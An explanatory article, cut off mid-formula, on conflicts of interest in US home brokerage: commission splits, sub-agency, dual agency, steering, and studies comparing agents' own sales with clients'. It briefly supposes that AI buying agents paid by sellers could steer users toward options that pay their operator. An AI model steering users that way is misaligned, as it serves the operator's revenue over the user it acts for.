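# How buying agents diverge from their clients: evidence from real estate brokerage and its lessons for AI shopping agents

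## How home sales are brokered and who pays the agents

Most people who buy or sell a home in the United States use a real estate agent, a licensed intermediary who advises on price, shows houses and carries offers between the two sides. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017) report in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* that agents helped with 88 percent of sales in 2014. The seller has traditionally paid the buyer's agent, who helps the buyer search and negotiate. Home sales therefore offer evidence on what happens when agents choose on a client's behalf but someone else pays them.

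An agent is a person, firm or AI system that acts or advises on someone else's behalf. Economists and lawyers call that other person the principal, while in home sales the usual word is client. Real estate agents work for a commission, usually a set percentage of the sale price. They are paid only if a sale goes through, so an agent who shows a couple forty houses earns nothing if the couple decides to keep renting.

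The same question now arises with AI buying agents, which are AI systems that search for products, recommend them or buy them for a user. Someone who needs a dishwasher might describe their kitchen and budget, and the system would compare models, recommend one and, with permission, order it. The company that operates the system may be paid by the user, by sellers or by a shopping platform. When sellers or platforms pay, the user is in roughly the same position as a home buyer.

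### From listing to closing

*The Residential Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (1983), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the steps of a home sale, which are still broadly the same. The seller first signs a listing contract with a brokerage firm, and the person at the firm who handles the sale is called the listing agent. The contract sets an asking price, a period and a commission. Under the usual form of contract, the exclusive right to sell, the seller owes the commission if the home sells within that period, even if the seller found the buyer.

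The listing agent then enters the home in the Multiple Listing Service (MLS), a local database that associations of brokers generally own and run for their members. The entry describes the property and lists its price. Until August 2024, when a lawsuit settlement changed the rules, it also included an offer of commission to any agent who brought a buyer.

The buyer finds an agent, explains what they want and can afford, and visits houses. According to FTC staff, the agent commonly mentioned the firm's own listings first and then turned to the MLS. This step has changed more than the others. Banerjee and Paciorek (2025) point out in *Commissions and Omissions* that buyers can now look up homes themselves on sites such as Zillow and Redfin.

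A buyer who likes a house makes an offer, typically below the asking price, and the two sides exchange counter-offers through their agents until they agree or give up. If they agree, they sign a contract and the buyer puts down a deposit. An escrow agent, a neutral third party, typically holds the contract and deposit while the buyer arranges a mortgage. At closing, title passes to the buyer and the escrow agent pays out the funds, including the commissions. The buyer's agent is paid under a separate contract that the buyer did not sign.

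### Where the commission goes

Barwick and colleagues work through the case of a $500,000 home with a commission of 5 percent, the norm around Boston. The seller owes $25,000. The listing firm keeps $12,500 and passes the other $12,500 to the firm of the buyer's agent. Each firm then shares its half with the individual who did the work. The median agent in a 2007 industry survey kept 60 percent, which here comes to $7,500 and leaves $5,000 for the firm. (Many firms raise the agent's percentage as the agent brings in more revenue, so a busy agent may do better.)

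By custom, the two firms usually split the commission evenly. The three economists collected 70 settlement statements from 39 brokerage offices in and around Boston and found that about 90 percent divided the commission equally. Rates vary more from place to place. Total commissions in the United States are typically between 5 and 6 percent, according to *Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025). Banerjee and Paciorek find that the average commission offered to buyers' agents fell slowly, from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent. Commissions and related costs came to about $170 billion in 2024, or 0.6 percent of US output.

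Under the contract, the seller pays the commission. But the cash at closing comes from the buyer, and Banerjee and Paciorek note that buyers may bear some or all of their agent's fee through a higher price. The agent's incentives depend on who sets the terms of the fee, and hardly at all on who ultimately bears it. The seller and the listing agent had settled those terms before the buyer's agent saw the house.

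### Why sellers came to pay the buyer's agent

The practice arose because brokers had trouble getting paid. According to FTC staff, American sellers in the early twentieth century commonly gave "open" listings, sometimes to as many as 20 brokers, and owed a commission only to the one who produced a buyer. Brokers undercut each other's rates to win business. They also kept listings secret, since a rival who heard of a house could go straight to its owner. Even after brokers had worked on a sale, the owner might sell directly to a neighbor and owe no commission.

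Brokers responded with the exclusive contract and the multiple listing service (MLS), which depended on each other. The exclusive contract guaranteed one firm its commission, but sellers had little reason to sign it unless that firm could reach as many buyers as 20 competing brokers would have. The MLS gave the firm that reach. Brokers had traded listings at weekly meetings since the late nineteenth century. The term "multiple listing" dates from 1907, and the services spread quickly in the 1920s. By 1977, an average of 93 percent of firms belonged to one.

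A pooled list works only if agents at other firms have a reason to bring their buyers to it. Only the seller's contract included a commission, so the listing firm shared it with the buyer's agent. In 1913 the trade association that later became the National Association of Realtors (NAR) adopted a code of ethics that told members to divide the regular commission equally with any fellow member who could produce a buyer. Barwick and colleagues write that the two fees were bundled into one payment to make it harder for buyers and sellers to avoid the charge by dealing with each other directly. NAR later required members to offer the buyer's agent some payment on every listing they put in its members' databases, although Barry and colleagues note that an offer of $1 would have satisfied the rule.

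Other countries have different arrangements for buyers' agents. Barwick and Wong (2019), in *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, report that buyers in Britain, China, Japan and Italy typically pay their own agent if they use one, and that buyers in Australia, Canada and Denmark commonly don't use an agent.

### Whom the buyer's agent served

For much of the twentieth century, the buyer's agent was paid with the seller's money and, in the view of the industry and most courts, also worked for the seller. This doctrine was called sub-agency. The seller hired a listing agent, who appointed every other MLS member as a subagent by posting the home there. Subagents owed the seller the same duty of loyalty as the listing agent did, a legal obligation to put the seller's interests before their own. An agent who spent three weekends showing homes to a family was therefore supposed to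 get the highest price out of them. In 1979, California's real estate commissioner spelled out that neither agent should suggest to a buyer that the seller might take less than the listed price, unless the seller had approved the tactic.

Few buyers knew that the agent handling their purchase represented the seller. Between December 1979 and January 1980, a polling firm working for the FTC staff asked 349 recent buyers whom they thought that agent had represented. About 57 percent said the buyer, roughly 10 percent said both buyer and seller, and only 19 percent said the seller. The rest thought that agents represented themselves. Among buyers who had dealt with an agent other than the listing agent, 72 percent believed that this agent represented them (71 percent in other passages of the staff report). Sellers made the same mistake. When the other agent came from a different firm, 74 percent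 of sellers thought that agent represented the buyer.

The survey's interviewers never defined "representing", so some buyers may only have meant that the agent was helpful. The respondents, drawn from a commercial mail panel, included too many married couples and only one Black buyer. Still, the buyers' behavior fits a belief that the agent represented them. Seventy-three percent had told the agent the highest price they would pay, and 83 percent assumed that the agent would keep such information confidential. Yet 66 percent of sellers said their agent had told them how high the buyer would probably go.

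Agents also passed information from sellers to buyers. Sixty-two percent of buyers had heard from the agent how low the seller might go, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to the seller. Agents seem to have put completing the deal ahead of either party's interests, and some in the trade were uneasy about that. In 1974 Joseph Doherty, a former president of NAR, said that no other profession, except possibly marriage counseling, worked this way.

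Buyers who believed that the agent served the seller were much less successful at bargaining down the asking price than buyers who believed that the agent served them or both sides. Legal duty is unlikely to explain the gap, because nearly all these agents owed their duty to the seller. Perhaps some agents worked for the buyer in practice, and the buyers noticed. Or perhaps buyers who got a poor bargain concluded afterwards that the agent had served the seller.

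The law did not require this arrangement. Barry Brown and Eric Green, two law professors who reviewed the agency law of all 50 states for the FTC staff, found no state that barred an agent from representing only the buyer, even when the seller paid the commission. Buyer's agents today do owe loyalty to the buyer, and Barry and colleagues report that the industry cites this duty as a reason to trust them. But until the rules changed in 2024, sellers still set the pay of the agent who negotiated against them. Consumers also remained confused after the duty changed. In an October 2018 survey reported in the Consumer Federation of America's *The Agency Mess* (2019), 55 percent said they did not understand the differences between the roles an agent can take, which still included subagent.

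### Three sources of divergence

An agent's interest can part from the client's for three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

An agent's marginal share is the part of each extra dollar of the sale price that the agent personally keeps. On the $500,000 home, it is 60 percent of half of the 5 percent commission, or 1.5 cents. A listing agent who holds out for another $10,000 gains $150, while the seller gains $9,500 after commission. If holding out takes several more weekends of open houses, the agent has good reason to recommend the offer already on the table. The buyer's agent has the same small share, but earns $150 more when the client pays $10,000 more. This gives the agent a weak incentive to let the client overpay and a stronger one to get the client to buy something, since the agent earns $7,500 if the client buys a home at that price and nothing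 if the client doesn't buy.

In dual agency, one agent or one firm represents both buyer and seller in the same sale, and the firm keeps the whole $25,000. The seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, so any advice on price that helps one client hurts the other. Changing the agent's marginal share does not remove this conflict. A larger share would give the agent more reason to favor the seller, and a flat fee would give the agent no stake in the price, but the two clients would still need opposite advice. The law generally allowed dual agency if both clients knew of it and agreed, though lawyers whom the FTC staff consulted or cited doubted that one person could honestly advise both sides on price.

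The remaining cause is unequal pay for different options. Suppose two $500,000 homes suit a buyer equally well, but one seller offers the buyer's agent's firm 2.5 percent and the other offers 2 percent. On a 60 percent split, the agent takes home $7,500 from the first house and $6,000 from the second. The $1,500 difference is ten times what the agent would gain from a $10,000 rise in price, and the agent can collect it just by showing the first house and leaving out the second. Directing a client toward options that pay the agent more, or away from those that pay less, is called steering. An AI buying agent faces the same kind of gap when some sellers pay its operator for a recommendation and others do not.

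Clients would object or go elsewhere if they could see any of this happening, but they mostly cannot. While the MLS carried commission offers, it showed them to agents but not to buyers. Banerjee and Paciorek cite recent surveys in which almost half of buyers and sellers did not know how much their agent had received, and over a third did not know that the fee was negotiable. People also buy homes too rarely to learn from experience.

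Concern for their reputation should discourage agents from failing clients, but only in ways that clients notice. Half of the buyers in the FTC survey had found their agent through a recommendation or because the agent was a friend or relative, and an agent who depends on word of mouth has reason to keep people happy. But a family that overpaid by $10,000, or never heard about a house three streets away, has no obvious reason to complain. In the same survey, 62 percent of buyers rated their satisfaction with the agent at 8 or more out of 10, and buyers who believed that the agent represented them were more satisfied than those who did not.

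## Agents who sell their own homes: the effect of a small share in the price

A listing agent who keeps 1.5 cents of each extra dollar has little reason to wait for a better offer. Another week on the market means more advertising, more showings and less time for other clients, so the agent gains from waiting only if their share of the price increase exceeds the cost of that week. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, put the weekly cost at $200 and the share at 1.5 percent, which means the price has to rise by more than $13,333 ($200 divided by 0.015). Even an agent who was certain that another week would raise the price by $13,000 would do better to close today.

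On a $300,000 house with a 6 percent commission, the owner would keep about $12,500 of that $13,333, a return of more than 4 percent in a week, and so would much rather wait. Agents who sell their own homes are in the owner's position. They may still have to pay the buyer's agent and their own firm, but they keep at least 95 cents of each extra dollar, so a price increase of about $210 covers the $200 cost of another week. Agents' sales of their own homes are a good benchmark for their sales of clients' homes because they know the market equally well in both cases but have over sixty times the stake in the price when the home is theirs.

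Levitt and Syverson compare agents with sharecroppers, who typically keep half the crop. At that share the break-even gain would be $400. Doubling an agent's share from 1.5 to 3 percent would only bring it down to $6,667, which may explain an earlier result that they cite. Henry Munneke and Abdullah Yavas compared ordinary agents with agents at RE/MAX, a brokerage chain where agents pay a fixed fee and keep the firm's whole commission, and found no difference in prices or time on the market. (Their sample was small, and RE/MAX probably attracts unusually productive agents.)

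A buyer's agent earns $150 less for every $10,000 off the price, so no discount, however large, rewards the agent for the effort of negotiating it. A bigger share of the price would make a listing agent more patient, but it would give a buyer's agent more reason to let the price rise. Because the amounts are small, though, agents probably fail buyers more often by not pushing for a discount than by trying to raise the price.

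### Why clients take advice they know is biased

A seller who understands commissions would still often be wrong to ignore an agent who recommends taking an offer, according to a model the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. They studied "cheap talk", meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener can't check. If the adviser knows much more than the listener, and their interests overlap enough, the listener does best to follow the advice despite knowing that it is slanted.

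Suppose, for example, that turning down the current offer could leave a home seller anywhere from $40,000 worse off to $40,000 better off, with every figure in between equally likely. The agent knows the figure, but the seller doesn't. The agent recommends waiting only if the seller would gain more than $13,333. If the agent says to accept, the seller can infer that waiting would bring something between a $40,000 loss and a $13,333 gain, or a $13,333 loss on average. The seller should therefore accept, even knowing the agent's cutoff.

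In one case out of six, that advice is wrong, because waiting would have brought a gain, though one smaller than $13,333. The bias costs the seller an average of about $1,100 per sale compared with honest advice. But following the biased advice still leaves the seller about $8,900 better off than deciding without advice.

An agent who wants a deal to go through has reason to call any acceptable offer superb, so the seller learns nothing from the word. Levitt and Syverson mention one way around this. When a really good offer arrived, the agent could promise to pay the seller for accepting it, and the seller could believe the promise because it would cost the agent money.

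A better-informed seller is harder to mislead. If an identical house next door has just sold, the seller may be able to tell that waiting is worth between $5,000 and $10,000. The agent will still recommend accepting the offer, but the seller can see that the advice is wrong. So if the theory is right, agents should hold out longer and get more for their own homes than for clients' identical homes, and the difference should be largest where clients know least.

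### Agents' own sales around Chicago

Levitt and Syverson tested both predictions on records from the MLS for northern Illinois, which showed whether the listing agent had an ownership interest in the house. They used single-family homes listed between 1992 and 2002 in 34 Cook County suburbs. To avoid counting houses that had been bought, renovated and resold, they dropped any that sold twice within three years. That left 98,038 sales, and the agent owned the house in 3,330 of them.

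Agents' homes sold for $48,445 more than other homes on the same block and took about 15 days longer. But agents also lived in larger and newer houses, with more fireplaces and master bathrooms. To allow for this, Levitt and Syverson ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of a gap remains after accounting for other measured differences:

log of price = β × (agent-owned) + house characteristics + city-and-year effect + block effect + error

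The agent-owned term is 1 if the agent owned the house and 0 if a client did, so β is roughly the percentage gap in price. They ran the same regression with days on the market in place of price.

With controls only for the size of the house and the average price level in each city and year, agents' own homes sold for 4.8 percent more than other homes and took 17 days longer to sell. Adding features such as age, style, building material and air conditioning, along with the listing agent's number of sales, cut the gap to 4.2 percent and 11 days. Adding words from the written description, such as "granite" and "handyman", reduced it to 3.8 percent and 10 days. Finally, comparing only houses on the same block left a gap of 3.7 percent and 9.5 days. On the median house, which sold for $208,000, 3.7 percent is about $7,700.

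To test whether the gap grows with the agent's knowledge advantage, they sorted blocks by how varied the houses were, using 21 styles such as ranch, colonial and Victorian. On a block of near-identical houses, a seller can learn a lot from the neighbors' sale prices. They also split the sales by period, because sellers were increasingly able to look up sale prices and listings online.

| Sales compared | Agents' extra price | Agents' extra days on the market |
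|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Blocks in the middle third | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| Listed 1992–1995 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| Listed 1996–1999 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| Listed 2000–2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 |

The price gap moves in the predicted direction in both comparisons. Judging by the standard errors, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the most varied and most similar blocks, or the fall between the early 1990s and 2000–2002. The small drop after 1999 could easily be noise.

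Agents also got a larger premium on their own homes when the buyer had no separate agent (5.2 percent) than when the buyer had one (3.3 percent). Clients' homes sold for the same price either way. Levitt and Syverson suspect that listing agents acting for a client bargained less hard with buyers who had no agent, because they stood to collect both halves of the commission and didn't want to risk losing the deal.

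### Better houses, more effort or more patience

Agents might own nicer houses in ways that an MLS entry doesn't capture. Levitt and Syverson reply that nicer houses should sell faster, whereas agents' houses sold more slowly. They also estimated that the gap would shrink to 3.4 percent in price and 5.7 days on the market if unmeasured differences between the houses worked like the measured ones. In another check, they compared each agent's own home with homes the same agent had sold for clients (agent fixed effects), to remove any difference in skill between agents who sell their own homes and agents who don't. The gap fell to 2.9 percent and 6.5 days.

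The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because in Levitt and Syverson's regression several attractive features go with both a higher price and a longer wait. Houses with "granite" in the description sold for about 9 percent more than otherwise similar houses and took 12 days longer, and listings for agents' own homes mentioned granite more often. Brick houses also sold for more and took longer. Perhaps the owners of expensive-looking houses ask for more and wait for the right buyer. From 2000 to 2002, agents got 2.9 percent more for their own homes with no statistically detectable extra wait, as one would expect if they just had somewhat better houses.

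Clients' homes around Chicago sold for less than agents' own but also sold sooner, so the pattern can't be explained only by agents working harder on their own sales. Levitt and Syverson again argue that extra work should lead to a faster sale, and *Agent Listing Inventory and Sales Performance Study 2013* (2014) gives this some support. It examines one East Coast market between 1999 and 2009, where homes whose agents had many listings, and so less time for each, took substantially longer to sell and tended to sell for less.

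Differences in patience probably explain only a small part of the average premium. Agents may be less pressed for money or time than other sellers and so hold out longer, but earning 3.7 percent for a wait of 9.5 days is equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 140 percent, and few clients are likely to be that impatient. Even at an annual rate of 20 percent, which is already high, the delay would justify only about half a percentage point of the premium. These figures are for the average sale, so a minority of clients may still have accepted much lower prices because a new job or a second mortgage forced them to move by a fixed date. A difference in willingness to take risks is a less plausible explanation, since an agent's house and income both depend on the same housing market.

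### What the descriptions of the houses reveal

The most serious challenge to the Chicago result came from Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), who made fuller use of the listing agents' descriptions. *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* covers sales around Atlanta from 2007 to 2016 and Phoenix from 2000 to 2013. With the usual controls, they first found familiar premiums for agent-owned homes, 3.3 percent in Atlanta and 4.1 percent in Phoenix, and then added the text of the descriptions to the analysis.

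Levitt and Syverson chose their list of about 60 words by hand. Liu and colleagues started with the 2,000 most common words in each city's listings and used a statistical procedure to select those that predicted either the price of a house or whether an agent owned it. The second group matters because agents tended to make small improvements, such as fresh paint or new appliances, before selling their own homes. The word "new" predicts little of the price compared with a mention of a lake view, so a procedure that selected words only for predicting price would drop it. The regression would then attribute the value of the new paint to the agent's skill at selling.

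When the regression included roughly 600 words from the descriptions in each city, the premium fell to 1.5 percent in Atlanta, where it was no longer statistically significant, and to 1.7 percent in Phoenix, where it was significant. As a check, the economists randomly shuffled the descriptions among the houses, and the premium returned to its original level. The drop therefore came from what the descriptions said about each house, not from adding 600 variables to the regression. The economists also found that agents' homes didn't stay on the market longer than clients' homes, except in Phoenix during the housing bust.

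Liu and colleagues conclude that agents do not use their knowledge at their clients' expense, and in the 2020 journal version they still attribute the earlier premiums to omitted variables. These conclusions go further than their estimates support. The Atlanta estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so it is compatible with no premium or with one of 3 percent. In Phoenix, a premium of 1.7 percent, or about $4,200 at the average price, remained after all the controls.

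It is also unclear whether the comparison should control for new paint. If agents know that repainting pays for itself and do it before selling their own homes, but don't press clients to do the same, the clients miss out on useful advice. Controlling for paint leaves that loss out of the estimate. But the agent had to pay for the paint, so the full 3 or 4 percent overstates what the client lost. Agents' reluctance to hold out for a better offer seems to cost sellers closer to 1 or 2 percent of the price than 4, and may cost them nothing in some markets.

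Two studies by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas partly fit each account. *Conflicts between principals and agents* (2005) found a premium of about 4.5 percent on agents' own houses in Texas, in sales from 1998 to 2002. These houses sold no faster than clients' houses. *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums* (2007) examined apartments, which vary less than houses and so leave less room for hidden differences in quality.

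Agents selling their own condominiums still received 3 to 7 percent more, by waiting longer. This counts against the idea that agents merely own better homes, though a renovated kitchen can make two apartments on the same floor differ widely in value. The result also fits poorly with the Chicago pattern. If uniform housing helps clients judge prices for themselves, the premium should have been smaller for condominiums than for houses, but it wasn't clearly smaller.

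### Whether online prices closed the gap

Levitt and Syverson attribute the fall in the premium during the 1990s to the internet. Sellers around Chicago could look up recent sale prices on the *Chicago Tribune* website, see a limited version of the MLS and get an automated estimate of their house's value. A seller with that information has less need to trust an agent's opinion. But most of the fall had already happened by 1996–1999, when internet use was only beginning to spread.

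In Atlanta and Phoenix, by contrast, the premium rose from the beginning to the end of the study by Liu and colleagues, before they added the text controls. Over the same years, sites such as Zillow and Redfin were making far more information public. If online price information had been shrinking the agents' advantage, the premium should have kept falling. It could have risen because agents were increasingly fixing up their homes before selling, but in that case the premium was a poor measure of their advantage to begin with. Either way, the evidence that online price information protects clients comes mainly from one market in one decade.

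### What the agents did differently

Even if the whole Chicago gap is real, the data don't show how it came about. Levitt and Syverson write that agents "trick" clients into selling too quickly, but their records contain prices and dates, and nothing that an agent said. An agent might have told a client that no better offer was coming while knowing otherwise. Or the agent might have believed it, having had little reason to check. Or the agent might have stopped holding open houses once there was an acceptable offer, and let the client conclude that no better one was coming.

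The last of these differs from the neglect that Levitt and Syverson rule out. An agent who does less work each week will sell the house more slowly, but one who wants the work to end sooner will sell it faster and for less. The faster, lower-priced sale matches the Chicago figures and doesn't require the agent to deceive the client.

Agents list their own homes at higher asking prices than clients' comparable homes, which suggests that the difference begins well before any offer arrives. At least part of the gap may come from the agent's initial advice on price, or from clients who wanted a low asking price because they were in a hurry. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a record of the advice and a way to change the agent's pay while keeping everything else the same. They can arrange this far more easily for an AI agent than for a person.

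The comparison also doesn't show whether clients would have done better without an agent. Agents' own sales show what a fully motivated expert can get, but a client might still gain from a partly motivated one. Bernheim and Meer (2008), in *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, studied this question on Stanford University's campus, where only faculty and some senior staff may own the roughly 800 homes. The university runs a free listing service, so sellers there don't need a broker to reach buyers. Sellers used a broker in 133 of the study's 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008.

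Homes sold through brokers fetched higher prices on average, but only because they were bigger and better. When Bernheim and Meer compared sales of the same home at different times, they found that using a broker lowered the price by 5.9 to 7.7 percent, not counting the commission. They take this to mean that the agent's bias cost sellers more than the agent's expertise was worth.

Bernheim and Meer also circulated an early version of the paper among the homeowners in late 2006. The share of sellers who used a broker then fell from 59.5 percent in 2006 to 28.6 percent in 2007. But the study covers only 133 sales, in a small and unusual market where the buyers are all colleagues. Bernheim and Meer say that the figures don't carry over directly to ordinary sellers, who in many places would also lose access to the MLS if they sold without a broker.

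### Agents who buy homes for themselves

Almost all of this evidence is about selling. Buyers are harder to study because property records usually make sellers easier to trace. Agarwal, He and colleagues (2019), in *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?*, solved this problem in Singapore by matching buyers' names to the public register of agents. Of 108,534 purchases of private apartments between 1995 and 2012, agents made 5,775 for themselves. These agents paid 2.54 percent less than other buyers of comparable homes.

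Agents may have got some of the discount because they bought slightly worse apartments. To check, the economists compared sales of the same apartment to an agent and to someone else, and found a discount of about 1.5 percent. This method accounts well for location and layout but not for condition, since an apartment can deteriorate between sales. The study also identified agents from a May 2014 register, so it will have missed those who had already left the trade and wrongly included buyers who became agents only after their purchase. These errors would tend to make the measured discount too small.

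As in the Chicago area, agents did best where prices were hardest to judge. They paid 1.3 percent less than other buyers in buildings where apartments sold for similar amounts, and 4.1 percent less in buildings with the widest spread of prices. Agents with more business also got larger discounts, about 3 percent compared with about 2 percent for agents with less.

Agarwal and colleagues also found the asking price for many sales from 2010 to 2012. Compared with other buyers, agents picked apartments with asking prices about 0.5 percent lower and then bargained the price down by 1.8 percent more. Most of their advantage therefore came from negotiation, with a smaller part from knowing about cheap homes. Agents also got discounts from sellers in financial trouble, but only after a court had declared those sellers bankrupt. They got none from investors, who presumably knew what their apartments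 were worth.

These figures show how much expertise can save a buyer who has every reason to use it. The comparison group was ordinary buyers, many of whom had no agent, so the figures don't show that agents shortchange the buyers they represent. In Singapore the seller pays the agent a commission of 1 to 2 percent, and buyers usually pay nothing. Still, the figures give an idea of what an American buyer could gain from an agent with the right incentive. On a $500,000 home, 2.54 percent is $12,700. A buyer's agent who negotiated that discount for a client would lose about $190 in commission. The discount may be similar or larger in the United States, since a 2016 study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that agents in Miami-Dade County paid 4 percent less than other buyers.

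In Singapore, however, agents got no premium when they sold their own homes. Commissions there are lower than in the United States, so agents probably keep an even smaller share of any increase in the price and should be more tempted to sell a client's home too soon. The Singapore result is therefore evidence against treating the Chicago gap as a general effect of percentage commissions.

The discount agents got as buyers also seems to have shrunk after October 2010, when Singapore set up a regulator for estate agents and barred any agent from representing both sides of a sale. It fell from 2.66 percent to 0.93 percent, though with only two years of later sales the change was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues credit the regulator and think technology is an unlikely cause, because the discount did not start to fall around 2007, when online searching was becoming common.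 But they also report that property websites multiplied after 2010, so the new rules and the new information reached buyers at about the same time.

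## One firm on both sides of a sale

Singapore has barred agents from representing both sides of a sale since 2010, but most US states allow it if both clients agree. The buyer and seller may share one agent, or two agents from the same firm may each represent one client.

Some states allow designated agency, in which a firm appoints a separate agent for each client. Each agent is supposed to keep their client's secrets from the other. Li and Waller (2018), in *Causation of Dual Agency Transactions?*, doubt that this solves the problem, because agents in one firm commonly share information and many firms hold weekly meetings about new listings. Other states allow transaction brokerage, in which the firm helps both sides complete the sale but represents neither and owes neither loyalty. The buyer and seller may each still think they have an agent.

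A buyer can also deal with the listing agent as a customer rather than a client. The agent then represents only the seller, and a buyer without a lawyer must bargain alone against an experienced professional.

One brokerage handles both sides of about 20 percent of North American home sales, known as in-house sales (Han and Hong 2015, *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*). A single agent handles both sides less often. *Double-Dipping by Real Estate Agents* (Brobeck 2021) found a rate of 9.4 percent among roughly 6,000 recent sales in twelve US cities and regions, ranging from 2.6 percent in Charlotte to 14.8 percent in Birmingham. The rate was 16.5 percent for homes sold for less than $150,000, about double the rate for more expensive homes.

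Agents are divided about the practice. In a 2011 survey by the trade publication Inman, 41 percent said it was common for one agent to work with both sides. 26 percent called it unacceptable, and another 32 percent called it "not desirable".

### What the agent can no longer tell either client

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. Suppose the seller's is $480,000, the buyer's is $510,000, and one agent knows both. If the buyer offers $490,000, an agent working only for the seller could advise holding out for more, and one working only for the buyer could advise standing firm. An agent who works for both can't properly give either piece of advice.

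Any price in that range suits the agent. Under the terms used earlier, an agent who collects both halves of the commission would take home $14,400 at the lowest price and only $900 more at the highest.

Most states require the seller to sign a form agreeing to dual agency. Brobeck writes that these forms typically use legal language and don't spell out what the seller loses, such as advice on how to get a higher price or refuse to pay for repairs. Sellers often see the form when their agent has already found a buyer and is telling them that signing will bring a quick sale, and few object.

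### Why firms want in-house sales

On a $500,000 home, a listing agent who also represents the buyer earns $15,000 instead of $7,500. A second buyer with an agent from another firm would have to offer $1 million for the listing agent to earn as much, although the seller would be better off with any offer above $500,000. The agent can lose half the payment by recommending the better offer, so this conflict is much stronger than the one created by an agent's small share of each additional dollar in the sale price.

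When two agents from the same firm handle the sale, each still earns $7,500, but the firm keeps $10,000 instead of $5,000. The firm could pay the buyer's agent a $500 bonus for choosing one of its listings and still keep an extra $4,500. Han and Hong add that in-house sales clear the firm's listings faster, which frees its agents to compete for new clients. In-house sales also make the firm more likely to be paid for its work with the buyer, who often has only a short contract with the agent or none.

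How often firms pay such bonuses is less clear. Han and Hong cite earlier researchers and a popular home-buying guide that describe the bonuses, but they had no pay records. Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, saw no sign that firms paid extra for in-house deals. They suggest that agents trade favors with colleagues instead. Agents told them that firms often hold meetings to match buyers with the firm's own listings, which would produce in-house sales even without a bonus.

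### Effects on sale prices

In 1984 Hawaii began requiring agents to tell both clients in writing when a sale was in-house, meaning that one firm employed the agents on both sides. Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Dual Agency*, used data on about 2,000 home sales from before the law and about 2,000 from after it. For each period, they ran a regression to compare in-house sales with two-firm sales of similar homes. In-house sales sold for 8.0 percent less before the law and 1.4 percent less afterwards. Li and Waller report from the same study that the in-house share of sales fell from 43.8 to 28.1 percent.

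Homes sold in-house also sold faster, by about 8.5 percent before the law and 8.1 percent after it. If sellers had been accepting low prices in return for a quick sale, most of this difference should have disappeared along with the discount. It didn't, which suggests that firms could arrange quick sales without such low prices but had little reason to get more for sellers who didn't know about the conflict. But the comparison has no control group. Hawaii's housing market may have changed for other reasons, and the law may have changed which homes sold in-house.

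Later studies mostly found smaller effects. Kadiyali and colleagues examined 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, from 2004 to 2007 and found that dual agency made no difference to the average price. They argue that two kinds of misconduct canceled out. An agent who knows that a buyer at the same firm would pay $520,000 for a house might advise the seller to list it at that price. With a different pair of clients, the agent might press the seller to accept a low offer.

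The evidence for this account is indirect. In an earlier version of the Long Island study, in-house sales that went through very quickly had higher list prices and sale prices than other quick sales, as one would expect if agents had set the price with a particular buyer in mind. But nobody recorded what the agents told their clients. An average effect of zero is compatible with harm to many buyers and sellers or to very few. The earlier version also found little difference between sales with one agent and those with two agents from the same firm, so giving each client a separate agent within the firm may not help much.

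The timing of the sale seems to matter too. Brastow and Waller (2013), in *Dual Agency Representation*, found that dual agency sales were most common near the beginning and the end of the listing contract. Early on, the agent may already know someone who wants the house. Near the end, the agent is about to lose the commission and has more reason to press the seller to take less. According to Li and Waller, in-house sales brought lower prices in both periods.

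Li and Waller also summarize a 2015 study by Ken Johnson, Zhenguo Lin and Jia Xie, who sorted dual agency sales by type of seller. Government-owned homes sold at a 25 percent discount and bank-owned homes at 5 percent, while agents' own homes sold at a premium of about 6 percent. Dual agency had no significant effect on the price when the seller was an ordinary individual. Perhaps dual agents can most easily act against the seller's interests when the seller is an institution whose staff have no personal stake in the price, though repossessed homes may also be in worse condition than the data show.

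The largest recent estimate comes from Zillow, which runs the most visited real estate website in the United States. Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) covers only sales from 2023 to 2025 in which a single agent represented both sides, 4.7 percent of the total. Zillow puts the loss at about $2,165 per home. It doesn't express that loss as a percentage of the price, but in the same release it equates a $4,230 loss on privately listed homes with 1.3 percent, so $2,165 is probably around 0.7 percent.

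Zillow took its automated estimate of each home's value from three months before the sale, adjusted it for local price changes, and compared it with the sale price. The typical ratio of sale price to adjusted estimate was slightly lower when one agent represented both sides. An automated estimate can't fully account for a leaking roof or a seller in a hurry, and either could produce a small gap. The $1.49 billion total is less certain than the loss per home, because about 6.8 million sales met Zillow's standards for the comparison but the total applies the result to all 15 million or so.

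Zillow has a commercial interest in the answer. Its website depends on public listings, and it earns money by connecting buyers with agents, who have no role when the listing agent finds the buyer. The trade publication RISMedia (2026) calls Zillow "far from objective" on the subject. RISMedia asked Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, to review the findings. He was not surprised by the direction of the results but said the dollar totals rested on very strong assumptions.

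### Whether buyers end up with the wrong house

Price studies can't show whether buyers got the house that suited them best. A family might pay a fair price for one of the firm's own listings and never learn that another firm had a better house near their children's school. Han and Hong tried to measure this kind of loss with data on more than 200,000 sales in a large North American city between 2001 and 2009.

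Their theory, set out in Han and Hong (2014), *In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, starts with an agent who can show the buyer either an outside house that fits well or an in-house one that fits less well. Each visit costs the buyer time and trouble. Some buyers will see both houses anyway, but others will stop if the first is good enough, so the order of the visits can decide the sale. The agent gains by showing the in-house listing first when

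pay from the in-house sale ÷ pay from the outside sale > 1 + deterrent

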